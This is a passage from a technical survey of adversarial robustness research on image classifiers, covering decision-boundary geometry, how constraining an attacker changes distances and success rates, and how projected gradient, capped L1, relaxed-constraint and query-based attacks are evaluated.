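where ζ is a constant somewhat above 1. If this holds, the distance grows by √(n/k) as before, with looser bounds (the lower one shrinks by a factor of 0.875 and the upper one grows by 1.45). The condition gets stricter as k falls, because the attacker has to go farther. For the CIFAR-10 numbers above, the ball's radius must be about 73 times the boundary distance, or 18 for an input at 0.25.

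This condition is demanding, and Fawzi and colleagues did not check it directly because κ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers and saw very little bending except at corners where the regions of several labels meet. The theorem allows such corners because it limits only the curvature of the boundary between two labels at a time. Their distance measurements are better evidence than the slices. On the ImageNet networks, the measured factor was slightly above √(n/k), which is consistent with a boundary that bends a little away from the images, although an imperfect search inside the subspace would produce the same excess.

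In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature numerically for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, using ten boundary points for each of 50 test images. Near the images, the ordinary network's boundary tended to bend away from them, and adversarial training made the boundary flatter. They also found much more curvature within subspaces built from successful attacks than within random ones. The square-root rule therefore has good support for random directions, but less for directions chosen because they are vulnerable to attack.

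### Success rates with fewer open features

Fawzi and colleagues measured distances without connecting them to success rates, but Godfrey and colleagues made that connection. They used projected gradient descent to attack three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, a nine-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each image, they chose a random set of its colour values and let the attacker change only those. They repeated the test over a range of budgets and set sizes in both L∞ and L2, using 10,000 images for ImageNet. They counted every wrong label as a success, including mistakes the classifier made before the attack, so their success rates start above zero.

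Attack success fell as the attacker was allowed to change fewer colour values, but it dropped sharply only when the attacker could change fewer than about 10% of them. An undefended network probably has adversarial examples so close to most images that many remain within the tested budgets even when the distance increases tenfold.

Godfrey and colleagues then plotted the success rate against the budget multiplied by (k/n)^{1/q}, which is the same as dividing the budget by r. In L∞ this means multiplying by k/n, and in L2 by its square root. The curves for different numbers of open values, which had been far apart, became almost identical on all three datasets. By this rule, an attacker who can change a tenth of the colour values with an L∞ budget of 8/255 does about as well as one who can change all of them with a budget of 0.8/255. They suggest using the rule to predict a restricted attacker's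 success from tests with full access.

The success rate and the mean distance of successes depend only on how many images lie at each distance, not on which images they are. If the curves match after rescaling, we can therefore treat every image's distance as having grown by the same factor when calculating these two metrics. The individual distances may still have grown by different factors, with the differences cancelling out across the set.

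Godfrey and colleagues found that the rescaling works less well for L1, which is again an exception. The linear formula suggests this, because under L1 the distance to the boundary depends on whether the attacker can still change the few inputs with the largest weights.

### Directions chosen with the gradient

In the experiments so far, the features or directions the attacker could change were chosen at random. An attacker who chooses them can do much better, and a defender who freezes the right features can weaken the attack more than random freezing does. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the difference with the alignment α. The gradient at x points in the direction where the classifier's score changes fastest, and α is the length of its projection onto the attacker's subspace when the gradient is scaled to length 1. The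 restriction doesn't weaken the attack when α = 1, but when α = 0 the subspace is at right angles to the gradient, and if the boundary is flat, no perturbation in the subspace works, however large.

Their main result is a lower bound on the success rate. Write M(x) for the score divided by the length of its gradient, which approximates the L2 boundary distance. Then, for budgets that are not too large,

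$$\text{success rate} \ \ge\ \Pr\big[M(x) \le \alpha\varepsilon/2\big] - u - g$$

where u is the share of inputs with an alignment below α and g is the share with a weak gradient. Apart from the factor of 2, which allows for a gradient that changes along the way, the budget ε has shrunk to αε. So 1/α plays the part of r. For one class of score functions, the convex ones, they also prove an upper bound of the same form without the 2.

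A random k-dimensional subspace has an alignment of about √(k/n), which gives the square-root rule again. The attacker can choose a better subspace by collecting the gradient directions at many inputs and keeping the few directions that account for most of their variation. If those directions account for 90% of it, then by Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem at least 87% of inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more, so their distances to a flat boundary at most double. A random subspace would need a quarter of all dimensions to reach an alignment of 0.5. If the gradients at different inputs are similar, the chosen subspace might need only a few dimensions.

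On simulated data with 784 features and on a network that separates handwritten zeros from eights, measured success rates stayed above the lower bound in every setting, for both random and chosen directions. One test used the most common gradient direction from 1,000 examples as the only perturbation for a separate set of inputs. The success rate rose rapidly with the perturbation budget. A random direction in 784 dimensions would typically have increased the distance to the decision boundary about 28-fold.

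Two constraint sets with the same number of dimensions can therefore have very different values of r, so knowing that the attacker controls 5% of the features is not enough to predict how much farther the attacker must go to reach the decision boundary.

### Smaller images are a different test

Comparing classifiers for small and large images may not reliably estimate the effect of restricting an attacker to fewer dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that confining an attacker to k dimensions is effectively the same as attacking a classifier whose inputs have k dimensions, which would support the comparison, but measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give reason to doubt it.

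They resized the images in three datasets to squares 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide and trained separate networks at each size. They used four architectures and four kinds of training or defence, for a total of 192 networks. For each network, they looked for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed the label of each correctly classified image, and recorded the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to change the label for 90% of these images.

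For the most robust network at each size, that figure fell between about 6 and more than 20 times as the side grew from 64 to 400 pixels. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of dimensions rises. But a mean squared change is an average over the image, and the large images have 39 times as many colour values. Multiplying by the number of values and taking the square root gives the L2 size:

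| Dataset, most robust network | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | L2 size, 64 pixels | L2 size, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 (photographs of dishes) | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB (AI-generated images) | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 0.93 | 1.22 |

The attacker usually needs a change with a larger L2 size on the large images than on the small ones. A MobileNet with adversarial training on ResynthDB was an exception, where the attacker needed an L2 size of 0.93 at 64 pixels and only 0.32 at 400.

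On Food-30, the L2 distance to the decision boundary at 64 pixels is less than half the distance at 400. If using small images were equivalent to restricting the attack on large ones, the square-root rule would make it about 6 times as large. The results differ probably because each image size has its own trained network, with its own boundary, whereas a constraint limits the attacker's options without changing the network. Measuring r therefore requires tests on one fixed network.

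### Which way the mean distance of successes moves

Suppose a constraint multiplies every distance by the same r and the budget stays at ε. The attack now succeeds when r·d(x) ≤ ε, or d(x) ≤ ε/r. The success rate is therefore F(ε/r), exactly what it would have been if the budget had shrunk to ε/r. The successful inputs are also the same ones. But each of their distances is r times as long, so the mean distance of successes is

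$$r\cdot m(\varepsilon/r)$$

instead of m(ε/r). In the earlier ten-input example, with a starting budget of 8, the two kinds of limit compare as follows:

| Limit on the attacker | Distances of the successes | Success rate | Mean distance of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none beyond the budget of 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 70% | 4.43 |
| budget halved to 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | 2.5 |
| all distances doubled, budget still 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 40% | 5.0 |

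Halving the budget cuts the success rate by the same amount as doubling the distances, but it lowers the mean distance instead of raising it. When the distances double, the lower success rate and the higher mean both make the model look more robust.

A constraint that lengthens every distance to the decision boundary can still make the success rate and the mean distance of successful attacks conflict. Suppose half the inputs lie at distance 1 and half at distance 7. With a budget of 8, the attack succeeds on all of them, and the mean distance is 4. If a constraint doubles the distances to 2 and 14, the attack no longer reaches the far half. The success rate falls to 50%, which suggests more robustness, but the mean over successful attacks falls to 2, which suggests less.

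A milder constraint on the same inputs raises the mean distance instead. If r is 1.1, the distances become 1.1 and 7.7, both groups stay within reach, and the mean is 4.4. Once r passes 8/7, the far group is out of reach and the mean falls from about 4.57 to 1.14. The mean then grows with r, because only the near group is left, and it exceeds 4 again once r is greater than 4.

To find the condition that separates the two outcomes, write s for ε/r and divide the new mean by the budget:

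$$\frac{r\cdot m(\varepsilon/r)}{\varepsilon} = \frac{m(s)}{s}$$

A larger r means a smaller s, so the mean distance of successes rises with r wherever m(s)/s falls as s grows. This condition holds when enlarging the budget by 1% raises the mean of the successes by less than 1%. In the ten-input example, m(4)/4 is 0.625 and m(8)/8 is 0.55, so the condition holds between these two points. With the two groups, m(4)/4 is 0.25 and m(8)/8 is 0.5, so it fails.

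The formula for m′ from the previous section turns this into a condition on the success rate. The ratio m(s)/s falls wherever

$$\frac{s\,f(s)}{F(s)} < \frac{m(s)}{s-m(s)}$$

The left side is the percentage by which the success rate grows when the budget grows by 1%. It is large when a small increase in budget produces many new successes, as at distance 7 in the counterexample.

If F(s) is proportional to some power s^a, the two sides are equal at every budget, and the mean of the successes is aε/(a + 1) whatever r is. The evenly spread distances of the previous section are the case a = 1. For the mean to rise, the success curve has to level off compared with a power law. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, this condition holds if the curve's slope keeps getting gentler as the budget grows. Distances that form one bell-shaped cluster on a logarithmic scale always pass this test,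 but distances that form two clusters with a gap between them can fail it.

Every real test set passes at a large enough budget ε. Once ε exceeds the longest distance, m(ε) stays constant as ε grows, so m(ε)/ε falls. At such budgets, a constraint that stretches the distances by a factor of r without pushing any beyond ε multiplies the mean by r.

### Distances on real images

Few papers publish enough to check the condition, but Paiton and colleagues come close. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per label, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed the predicted label. They then repeated the search, requiring each new perturbation to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until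 they had 50 directions.

The results include accuracy at several perturbation lengths. The share of images whose boundary lies within a given distance is one minus the ratio of accuracy at that length to accuracy at length zero. The "second" and "tenth" columns are for the second and tenth directions the search found.

| Distance at most | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, nearest | Adversarially trained, second | Adversarially trained, tenth |
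|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 7% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

The ordinary network's nearest distances cluster below 0.25. At a budget of 0.5, doubling every distance would lower the success rate only from 100% to 98%. The mean distance for successful attacks would almost double, from about 0.12 to 0.23, assuming the distances are spread evenly between the published points.

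For the adversarially trained network, the success rate is nearly proportional to the budget up to 1: 5% at 0.1, 28% at 0.5 and 60% at 1. The distances in that range are therefore spread almost evenly, so multiplying them all by a common factor barely changes the mean over successful attacks. With the same interpolation, doubling the distances would cut the success rate at a budget of 1 from 60% to 28%, while the mean would move only from 0.52 to 0.53. At a budget of 2, where the curve has begun to level off, the success rate would fall from 97% to 60% and the mean would rise from 0.90 to 1.05.

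Neither network shows the two separate clusters of the counterexample, so on this evidence an even stretch should leave the mean about the same or raise it. The evidence is thin because a hundred images and five distances are too few to rule out a small gap. At the lowest budgets, the ratio m(s)/s for the adversarially trained network even seems to rise slightly with s, though this could be chance, since only 12 images lie within 0.25. The search also gives only upper bounds on the true distances.

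Paiton and colleagues repeated the work with 500 handwritten digits and found much longer distances. For their adversarially trained digit network, 30% of images lie within a distance of 2 from the decision boundary and 99% within 4, so doubling the attack budget from 2 to 4 more than triples the success rate. By contrast, architecture made little difference on CIFAR-10. A much larger network gave distances similar to the ResNet-50's after ordinary training and somewhat longer ones after adversarial training.

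### When a constraint lengthens distances unevenly

Real constraints rarely stretch all distances by one factor. A rule might block exactly the change that made an input easy to attack and leave another input untouched. Three versions of the ten-input example, all at budget 8, show how much this matters:

| Effect of the constraint | Distances of the successes | Success rate | Mean distance of successes |
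|---|---|---|---|
| no constraint | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 70% | 4.43 |
| the four nearest inputs move out by 4 each | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 70% | 6.71 |
| the four nearest inputs lose every route | 6, 7, 8 | 30% | 7.0 |
| all inputs at 6 or more double in distance | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | 2.5 |

If a constraint mostly affects inputs near the boundary, the mean distance over successful attacks rises, and it can rise a great deal without any change in the success rate. If it mostly affects distant inputs, the mean falls because attacks on those inputs fail, as they would under a smaller budget. A constraint never shortens the distance for any input, so the mean cannot fall unless the attacker succeeds on fewer inputs.

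Paiton and colleagues' second direction is the shortest perturbation at right angles to the nearest one, so its length is the distance to the boundary for an attacker who may not use any part of the nearest perturbation. For the adversarially trained network, this constraint increases short distances by a larger factor than long ones. The distance within which 5% of images reach the boundary increases more than 2.5 times, from 0.1 to over 0.25. The distance for 60% of images increases from 1 to less than 2. By the tenth direction, the 5% distance is above 0.5, more than five times its starting value, while the 60% distance is still below 2.

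At a budget of 1, blocking the nearest direction cuts the success rate from 60% to 40%. The mean distance of successes rises from about 0.52 to 0.67. A common factor of about 1.45 would have produced the same success rate, but with a mean of only 0.53. So nearly all of the rise comes from the uneven stretch. (These means again rely on interpolation, and they compare whole distributions, because the published figures don't follow individual images.)

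No real attacker faces exactly this constraint, because the blocked direction differs for each image. A defender might approximate it by preventing changes to the features the classifier relies on most. The figures may mean that the few images very near the boundary of an adversarially trained network are close to it in only one or two unusual directions. With those directions blocked, these images are about as hard to attack as the rest.

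Other limits affect distant inputs more. A cap on the change to each coordinate often allows small perturbations but blocks large ones. A boundary that bends away from the inputs also makes a limit more restrictive at greater distances. In the circle example with radius 5, the limit multiplied the distance to the boundary by 2.14 for an input 0.2 away, and an attacker starting 1 away never reached it. Paiton and colleagues found this kind of bend around ordinary networks, so when an attacker is confined to a few directions, attacks on distant images could start failing sooner than the square-root rule predicts, which would lower the mean distance among successful attacks.

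The valid range of pixel values also affects the distance, and the effect varies by dataset. When Paiton and colleagues sampled random directions within their subspaces, some of the boundary points they found lay outside the range of possible images. For CIFAR-10, at least 40% of the sampled directions still led to a valid image with a new label for the ordinary network, and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. Handwritten digits consist mostly of pure black and pure white, and those pixels can change in only one direction. In six-dimensional subspaces around the ordinary digit network, 90% of the directions met the boundary only outside the valid range. For an attacker restricted to one of those directions, the constrained distance is infinite, even if the unconstrained distance is small.

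## Can a more restricted attacker find adversarial examples more easily?

A more restricted attacker can find adversarial examples more easily if its search is incomplete. Real attacks try a limited number of perturbations and miss some that work, so a constraint that keeps the search away from useless perturbations can raise the measured success rate. The constraint doesn't create any new adversarial examples, so an attacker that always finds one when it exists would never gain from it.

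Suppose an input has one feature, and its label changes once that feature rises by 3. If the attacker may change the feature by anything from −4 to 4, the changes between 3 and 4 succeed, which is 1/8 of the allowed range. This share is the density of successful perturbations. An attacker who guesses at random needs eight guesses on average. If the attacker may only raise the feature, the allowed range shrinks to 0 to 4, the density rises to 1/4, and the average falls to four guesses. The constrained distance is 3 in both cases.

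With five guesses, the attacker succeeds 49% of the time with the wide range and 76% with the narrow one, so by this measure the model would look less robust under the stricter constraint.

Tightening the constraint in other ways makes the search harder. For example, lowering the budget from 4 to 3.5 leaves a range of −3.5 to 3.5. Only 1/14 of that range succeeds, so the attacker needs 14 guesses on average. The fraction of perturbations that succeed rises only if the constraint removes a smaller share of the successful perturbations than of all perturbations.

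### How a projected gradient attack searches

An attacker who knows the model's parameters doesn't have to guess, because the gradient of the loss shows which small changes raise it fastest. Projected gradient descent uses that information one step at a time. For an L∞ budget, Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, write a step as

$$\delta'_k = \delta_k + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta_k, y)\big), \qquad \delta_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}(\delta'_k, \varepsilon)$$

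The attack runs as follows:

1. Start at the original input or at a random allowed perturbation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result is outside the constraint set, replace it with the nearest allowed perturbation. This is the projection.
5. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise go back to step 2.

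The loss usually has many local peaks, so the attack can get stuck on one where the model still predicts the correct label. The peak it reaches depends on its starting point and every projection along the way. If projecting the same step onto two constraint sets gives different points, the next gradients differ too, and the two searches can end up far apart.

For example, suppose three colour values start at 0, the L1 budget is 1, and a step lands on (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), for a total change of 1.6. Projecting to the nearest perturbation within the budget gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), which undoes the change to the third value. If a cap also prevents any value from changing by more than 0.4, the nearest allowed perturbation is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which still has a total of 1 but changes all three values. The cap has moved the search to a point it would not otherwise have visited.

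### Capping each colour value in an L1 attack

Shirian and colleagues tested how much of an L1 attack's success depends on large changes to a few colour values. They kept the total budget B fixed and lowered the cap c on the change to each value in steps (1, 64/255, 32/255, 16/255, 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255), which gives seven nested sets.

To stay inside each set, they project a proposed perturbation v onto the budget, the cap and the valid range at once. Each coordinate of the result is

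$$z_i = \operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0),\ \ell_i,\ u_i\big)$$

with ℓ_i = max(−c, −x_i) and u_i = min(c, 1 − x_i). The number λ is an amount that the projection takes off every change before applying the limits. If the result at λ = 0 already fits the budget, as in the capped example above, the projection stops there. Otherwise it looks for the λ at which the total equals B. Raising λ never increases the total, so the program can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

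The study added this projection to three existing attacks without changing anything else. APGD-L1 is a projected gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. At each step, SLIDE changes only the colour values with the largest gradients, about 1% of the total. FMN-L1 searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Each attack ran for 100 steps against each of six ordinary networks, giving 18 settings, with B = 4 for CIFAR images and B = 20 for ImageNet. For each setting, the study reports the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate.

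The table gives the success rate without a cap, the rate at the selected cap, and that cap in 255ths.

| Network and dataset | APGD-L1 | SLIDE | FMN-L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 96.04% → 92.65% (16) | 90.80% → 88.60% (32) | 95.98% → 92.29% (16) |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.91% → 93.02% (8) | 89.31% → 88.09% (32) | 96.40% → 94.97% (16) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 97.48% → 93.88% (8) | 93.34% → 91.75% (32) | 96.15% → 92.41% (8) |
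| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 97.38% → 98.26% (2) | 91.40% → 87.29% (8) | 92.22% → 89.87% (2) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 89.03% → 84.99% (4) | 86.29% → 83.42% (8) | 89.69% → 88.77% (8) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 63.50% → 67.25% (4) | 71.12% → 68.25% (8) | 76.00% → 74.00% (16) |

The main finding is how tight the caps could be. When the selection rule required a cap to retain at least 95% of success, the median selected cap was 8/255 and none exceeded 32/255. The median share of success retained was 97%, but this partly reflects the rule's 95% minimum. When Shirian and colleagues required 99% retention instead, the median cap rose to 32/255 and the largest to 64/255.

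Under the cap, the attacks spread the change over more values. The median of the largest single change fell by 80%. The effective support, the squared L1 size divided by the squared L2 size, roughly counts the values over which the change is spread. In the three-value example, it rises from 1.7 to 2.8. In the attacks, it grew to 2.8 times its uncapped value. With a cap of 2/255, an attacker can still use the whole budget of 4 by changing 510 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values.

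Capped perturbations were still more spread out than uncapped ones when both changed the same image by the same total amount. For APGD-L1 on ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it. Adding the cap also reduced LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, by 68%. The researchers note that this doesn't show that people would fail to notice the changes.

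### When success rises under a tighter cap

In two of the 18 settings, the attack succeeded more often at the selected cap than without one. The larger increase was for APGD-L1 on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, where the success rate rose from 63.50% without a cap to 67.25% with it. At the looser cap of 32/255, the rate was 78.75%, which was the largest gain over an uncapped run among the ordinary networks.

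Shirian and colleagues attribute such rises to the search, because any perturbation that obeys the 32/255 cap is also allowed without it. The uncapped attacker could therefore have succeeded on at least 630 of the 800 images, but it succeeded on only 508. FMN-L1 reached 76% without any cap, which confirms that APGD-L1 missed many adversarial examples.

The rise also makes the retention figure depend on the baseline. The 4/255 cap retains 106% of the uncapped success rate, but 85% of the best rate APGD-L1 achieved at any cap, which would fail the study's 95% test.

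They checked the explanation on 700 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 labels correctly. They ran APGD-L1 up to five times per image, with a different random seed each time, and kept the perturbation with the highest loss.

| Search effort | No cap | Cap of 64/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1, one run | 88.71% | 92.71% | 4.00 points |
| APGD-L1, best of three runs | 91.71% | 94.00% | 2.29 points |
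| APGD-L1, best of five runs | 92.43% | 94.43% | 2.00 points |
| FMN-L1, 500 steps | 90.29% | 95.00% | 4.71 points |

More search halved the gap for APGD-L1, as expected if the gap arose because the uncapped search was less thorough. After five runs, the attack had succeeded on 643 images in both conditions, on 18 only with the cap, and on four only without it. Together, these results show that at least 95% of the images have an adversarial example in the uncapped set, although the uncapped attack found one for only 92.43%.

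Because the capped set lies inside the uncapped one, the gap must come from the search, but this doesn't explain why the cap helps. The uncapped L1 projection may put most of the budget on a few colour values early on, which makes it hard to move later. A cap would force the attack to spread the budget over more values, but the study doesn't test this explanation. The uncapped runs also used each attack's original projection, while the capped runs used the new joint one, so some of the difference could come from the projection code. Running the joint projection at c = 1 would separate the two effects.

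### Caps on adversarially trained networks

Shirian and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained networks with APGD-L1 and SLIDE, and the results are harder to summarize. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks behaved somewhat like the ordinary ones. APGD-L1 kept 97% of its success at a cap of 32/255, though it succeeded on only 8.65% of images to begin with. For a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, both attacks needed a cap of 64/255.

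The differences were largest for two networks trained against L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. On both, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success at every cap tested. This makes sense because these networks were trained on small changes to every colour value. That training doesn't directly target their weakness to large changes in a few values, and the cap rules out such changes.

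SLIDE, by contrast, kept all its success on the same ImageNet network at a cap of 4/255. But without a cap it had succeeded on only 44 of the 731 images, compared with 152 for APGD-L1. A weak attack can retain 100% of its success under a tight cap because it never found the examples that the cap rules out. Retention therefore depends on the attack as well as the network, so SLIDE's result doesn't establish that large changes hardly matter.

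### Clipping after the search

A simpler way to enforce a cap is to run the ordinary attack and then reduce any change above the cap to the cap. In the three-value example, clipping (0.7, 0.3, 0) at 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.3, 0). The total is now 0.7, so 0.3 of the budget is unused. If the label flips once the three changes add up to 0.9, the clipped perturbation fails, but (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) succeeds under the same cap.

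Shirian and colleagues compared the two methods on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, using ResNet-18, a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255:

| Attack | Clipped afterwards | Cap enforced during the search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 46.72% | 92.21% | 45.49 points |
| FMN-L1 | 3.83% | 91.94% | 88.11 points |

The cap protects at most 8% of these images, but someone who saw only the clipped FMN-L1 result would conclude that it protects 96%. Clipping probably weakens FMN-L1 more than APGD-L1 because FMN-L1 searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so it ends just past the decision boundary and almost any clipping moves the image back across. APGD-L1 keeps raising the loss within a fixed budget, which leaves some margin past the boundary.

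Both columns use the same constraint set, so the poor results after clipping reflect how the researchers enforced the constraint. A low success rate under a new constraint is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attack's search included the constraint.

### Loosening the constraint during the search

Some attacks take the opposite approach and let the search leave the constraint set temporarily, bringing it back before counting a success. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, explain why this might help. The loss in an ordinary projected gradient attack does not account for the projection, so the gradient may keep pointing out of the ball while the successful perturbations inside it lie in another direction. Each projection then undoes part of the progress.

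Their attack adds the constraint to the loss. For each colour value, it measures how far the perturbation has gone beyond its limit, and it adds up the squares of these overruns:

$$w\,L_{\text{label}} + (1-w)\sum_i \text{overrun}_i^2$$

L_label falls as the network's output moves towards the attacker's chosen wrong label. The weight w starts at 0.1. If the perturbation goes more than a threshold distance outside the ball, the attack halves w, which makes staying inside more important. The threshold moves closer to the ball every 15 steps. At each step, the attack also clips a copy of the perturbation to fit the original constraint and tests that copy, so every recorded success satisfies the constraint.

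Lin and colleagues compared the new attack with Auto-PGD, a projected gradient attack that sets its own step sizes, on adversarially trained networks. They report that it found on average 0.9–4.2% more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 8.6–13.6% more on ImageNet than Auto-PGD with its earlier loss functions. Most of that advantage comes from their new loss for reaching the chosen label. When Auto-PGD also used this loss, the new attack found 0.3–1.3% more adversarial examples in 11–19% less computing time. Leaving the ball may not explain all of this remaining gain, because the new attack also uses the size of each gradient instead of only its sign, and the researchers tuned its starting threshold for each defence.

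On one CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of 16/255, the new attack found 199 adversarial examples per 10,000 attempts that Auto-PGD, using the same loss, missed, while Auto-PGD found 165 that the new attack missed.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, keep the projection but vary its limit in a fixed 30-step cycle. With a budget of 8/255, the limit is 12/255 for the first ten steps and then returns to 8/255, except for one later step that pulls the perturbation back to 4/255 to help it escape a local peak. The next cycle uses limits of 10/255 and 6/255, and the deviations from 8/255 continue to halve with each cycle. As in Lin and colleagues' method, only perturbations within the original budget count as successes.

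Pan and colleagues compared their attack with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, on 105 defended networks. Their attack gave a lower robust accuracy on 95 of them. It used 38 times fewer forward passes through the network and 16 times fewer backward passes, which compute gradients.

Relaxing the constraint accounts for only a small part of this. They removed it from the attack and left everything else unchanged on six networks, and robust accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.27 percentage points. Three of these networks show how the versions compare:

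| Network | AutoAttack | Without relaxation | With relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 73.71% | 73.71% | 73.59% |
| CIFAR-10, second | 72.08% | 72.12% | 71.85% |
| CIFAR-100, most robust | 42.67% | 42.76% | 42.57% |

The attack roughly matches AutoAttack without relaxation and slightly outperforms it with relaxation. The savings in computation probably come mostly from other choices, such as repeating the attack only on images whose predicted label came close to changing.

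These small gains do reveal adversarial examples that a standard test misses. On one CIFAR-10 network, Pan and colleagues used their attack to find adversarial examples within the budget for 18 images that a single run of AutoAttack had counted as robust. They then reran AutoAttack on each image with 100 random seeds. It never succeeded on ten of the images, and on the other eight it succeeded with between 5% and 47% of the seeds.

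Either tightening or loosening the constraints can help an attack find more adversarial examples, because both change the path of its search. The size of the gain depends on how thorough the original search was. APGD-L1 had missed many adversarial examples on ViT-B/16, whereas AutoAttack had missed very few.

### Density and adversarial sparsity

The opening example measured the density of adversarial examples directly, which is impractical with thousands of features. Olivier and Raj note that adversarial examples take up too little of an L2 ball to estimate their share by random sampling. They still consider the share important. If a defence removed 99% of the successful perturbations around every input, robust accuracy would still be 0%, the same as with no defence, because a perfect attacker needs only one per input.

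Their alternative, adversarial sparsity, measures how large a randomly placed region must be to contain a successful perturbation. In L∞, they consider only perturbations that change every input coordinate by exactly +ε or −ε. They draw one of these at random, put the coordinates in a random order, and let the attacker reverse the signs of the first m. Sparsity is the smallest m at which a projected gradient attack succeeds, averaged over 100 random draws. In L2, they use the angle around a random direction instead. Higher sparsity means that successful perturbations are harder to find.

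Olivier and Raj show that if k of the 2ⁿ sign patterns succeed and are scattered at random, sparsity tends to vary like n − log₂ k. The density is k/2ⁿ, so this equals log₂(1/density). Each halving of the density therefore adds about one to the sparsity, and a defence that removes 99% of successful patterns adds about 6.6.

Real adversarial examples are not scattered at random, and the link can fail badly. Olivier and Raj describe a case where a perturbation succeeds whenever it raises one particular pixel value, so half of all patterns succeed. Sparsity is zero if the random starting pattern raises that value. Otherwise, the attacker must go through the coordinates in random order until that one comes up, which takes about 1,536 coordinates on average for a CIFAR image. The overall average is about 768, far above the value for any network they tested, even though two random guesses would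 usually be enough to fool this network.

Sparsity can differ between models with the same robust accuracy. An undefended ResNet-18 had an L∞ sparsity of 56.8 and a robust accuracy of 0%. Compressing each image as a JPEG before classification raised sparsity to 80.9 but left robust accuracy at 0%. Olivier and Raj infer that compression removes some successful perturbations but leaves at least one for every image. The same defence slightly lowered sparsity in L2, so the benefit doesn't extend to every constraint set.

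Adversarial training raised L∞ sparsity to between 202 and 277, but the network with the best robust accuracy, 65.83%, had the lowest sparsity of the group, and the one with the highest sparsity had a robust accuracy of 47.19%. The average sparsity covers only inputs on which the attack succeeds, so it has the same selection problem as the mean distance of successful attacks. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects inputs with few successful perturbations, which leaves the easier targets in the average.

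### Low-frequency perturbations and query cost

The density of adversarial examples matters most to attackers who can't compute gradients. An attacker who can only submit images and read the labels has to try directions at random, and each trial uses a query. Researchers have reduced the number of queries needed by sampling low-frequency perturbations, which are patterns that change gradually across an image.

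*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) proposes the restriction for this reason and finds that random low-frequency noise changes the predicted label much more often than ordinary random noise. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, and samples only the low-frequency ones. *QEBA* (2020) and *GSBA^K* (2025) also sample this way. One setting in *GSBA^K* keeps 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image.

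The saving depends on which dimensions remain. If the attacker is confined to k of n dimensions, the constrained distance to a flat boundary grows by 1/α, where α is the alignment from Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem. But a random direction within the subspace typically has a component of α/√k along the gradient, compared with 1/√n in the full space. Each guess therefore points more strongly towards the boundary by a factor of

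$$\alpha\sqrt{n/k}$$

For a randomly chosen subspace, α is about √(k/n), so the factor is 1 and the restriction saves nothing. If a sixteenth of the dimensions captured half the gradient's length, so that α = 0.5, the factor would be 2. The nearest adversarial example would then be twice as far away, but each random guess would make twice as much progress. (The value 0.5 is only for illustration. *QEBA* and *GSBA^K* both hold that low frequencies contain much of the gradient's information.)

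Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, measured the reduction in queries. They modified the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original, drawing a random sideways direction at each step. They drew these directions from Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics, instead of ordinary random noise. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 images, each with a specific wrong label as the target. An attack succeeded once the image was within an L2 distance of 25.89 of the original.

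| Queries allowed | Ordinary noise | Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 17% | 31% |
| 15,000 | 33% | 57% |

With Perlin noise, the attack did nearly as well after 5,000 queries as the original attack did after 15,000. Brunner and colleagues conclude that smooth patterns contain a higher concentration of adversarial directions. They inferred this from the attack's success and did not count the directions, but the allowed perturbation was the same size for both kinds of noise.

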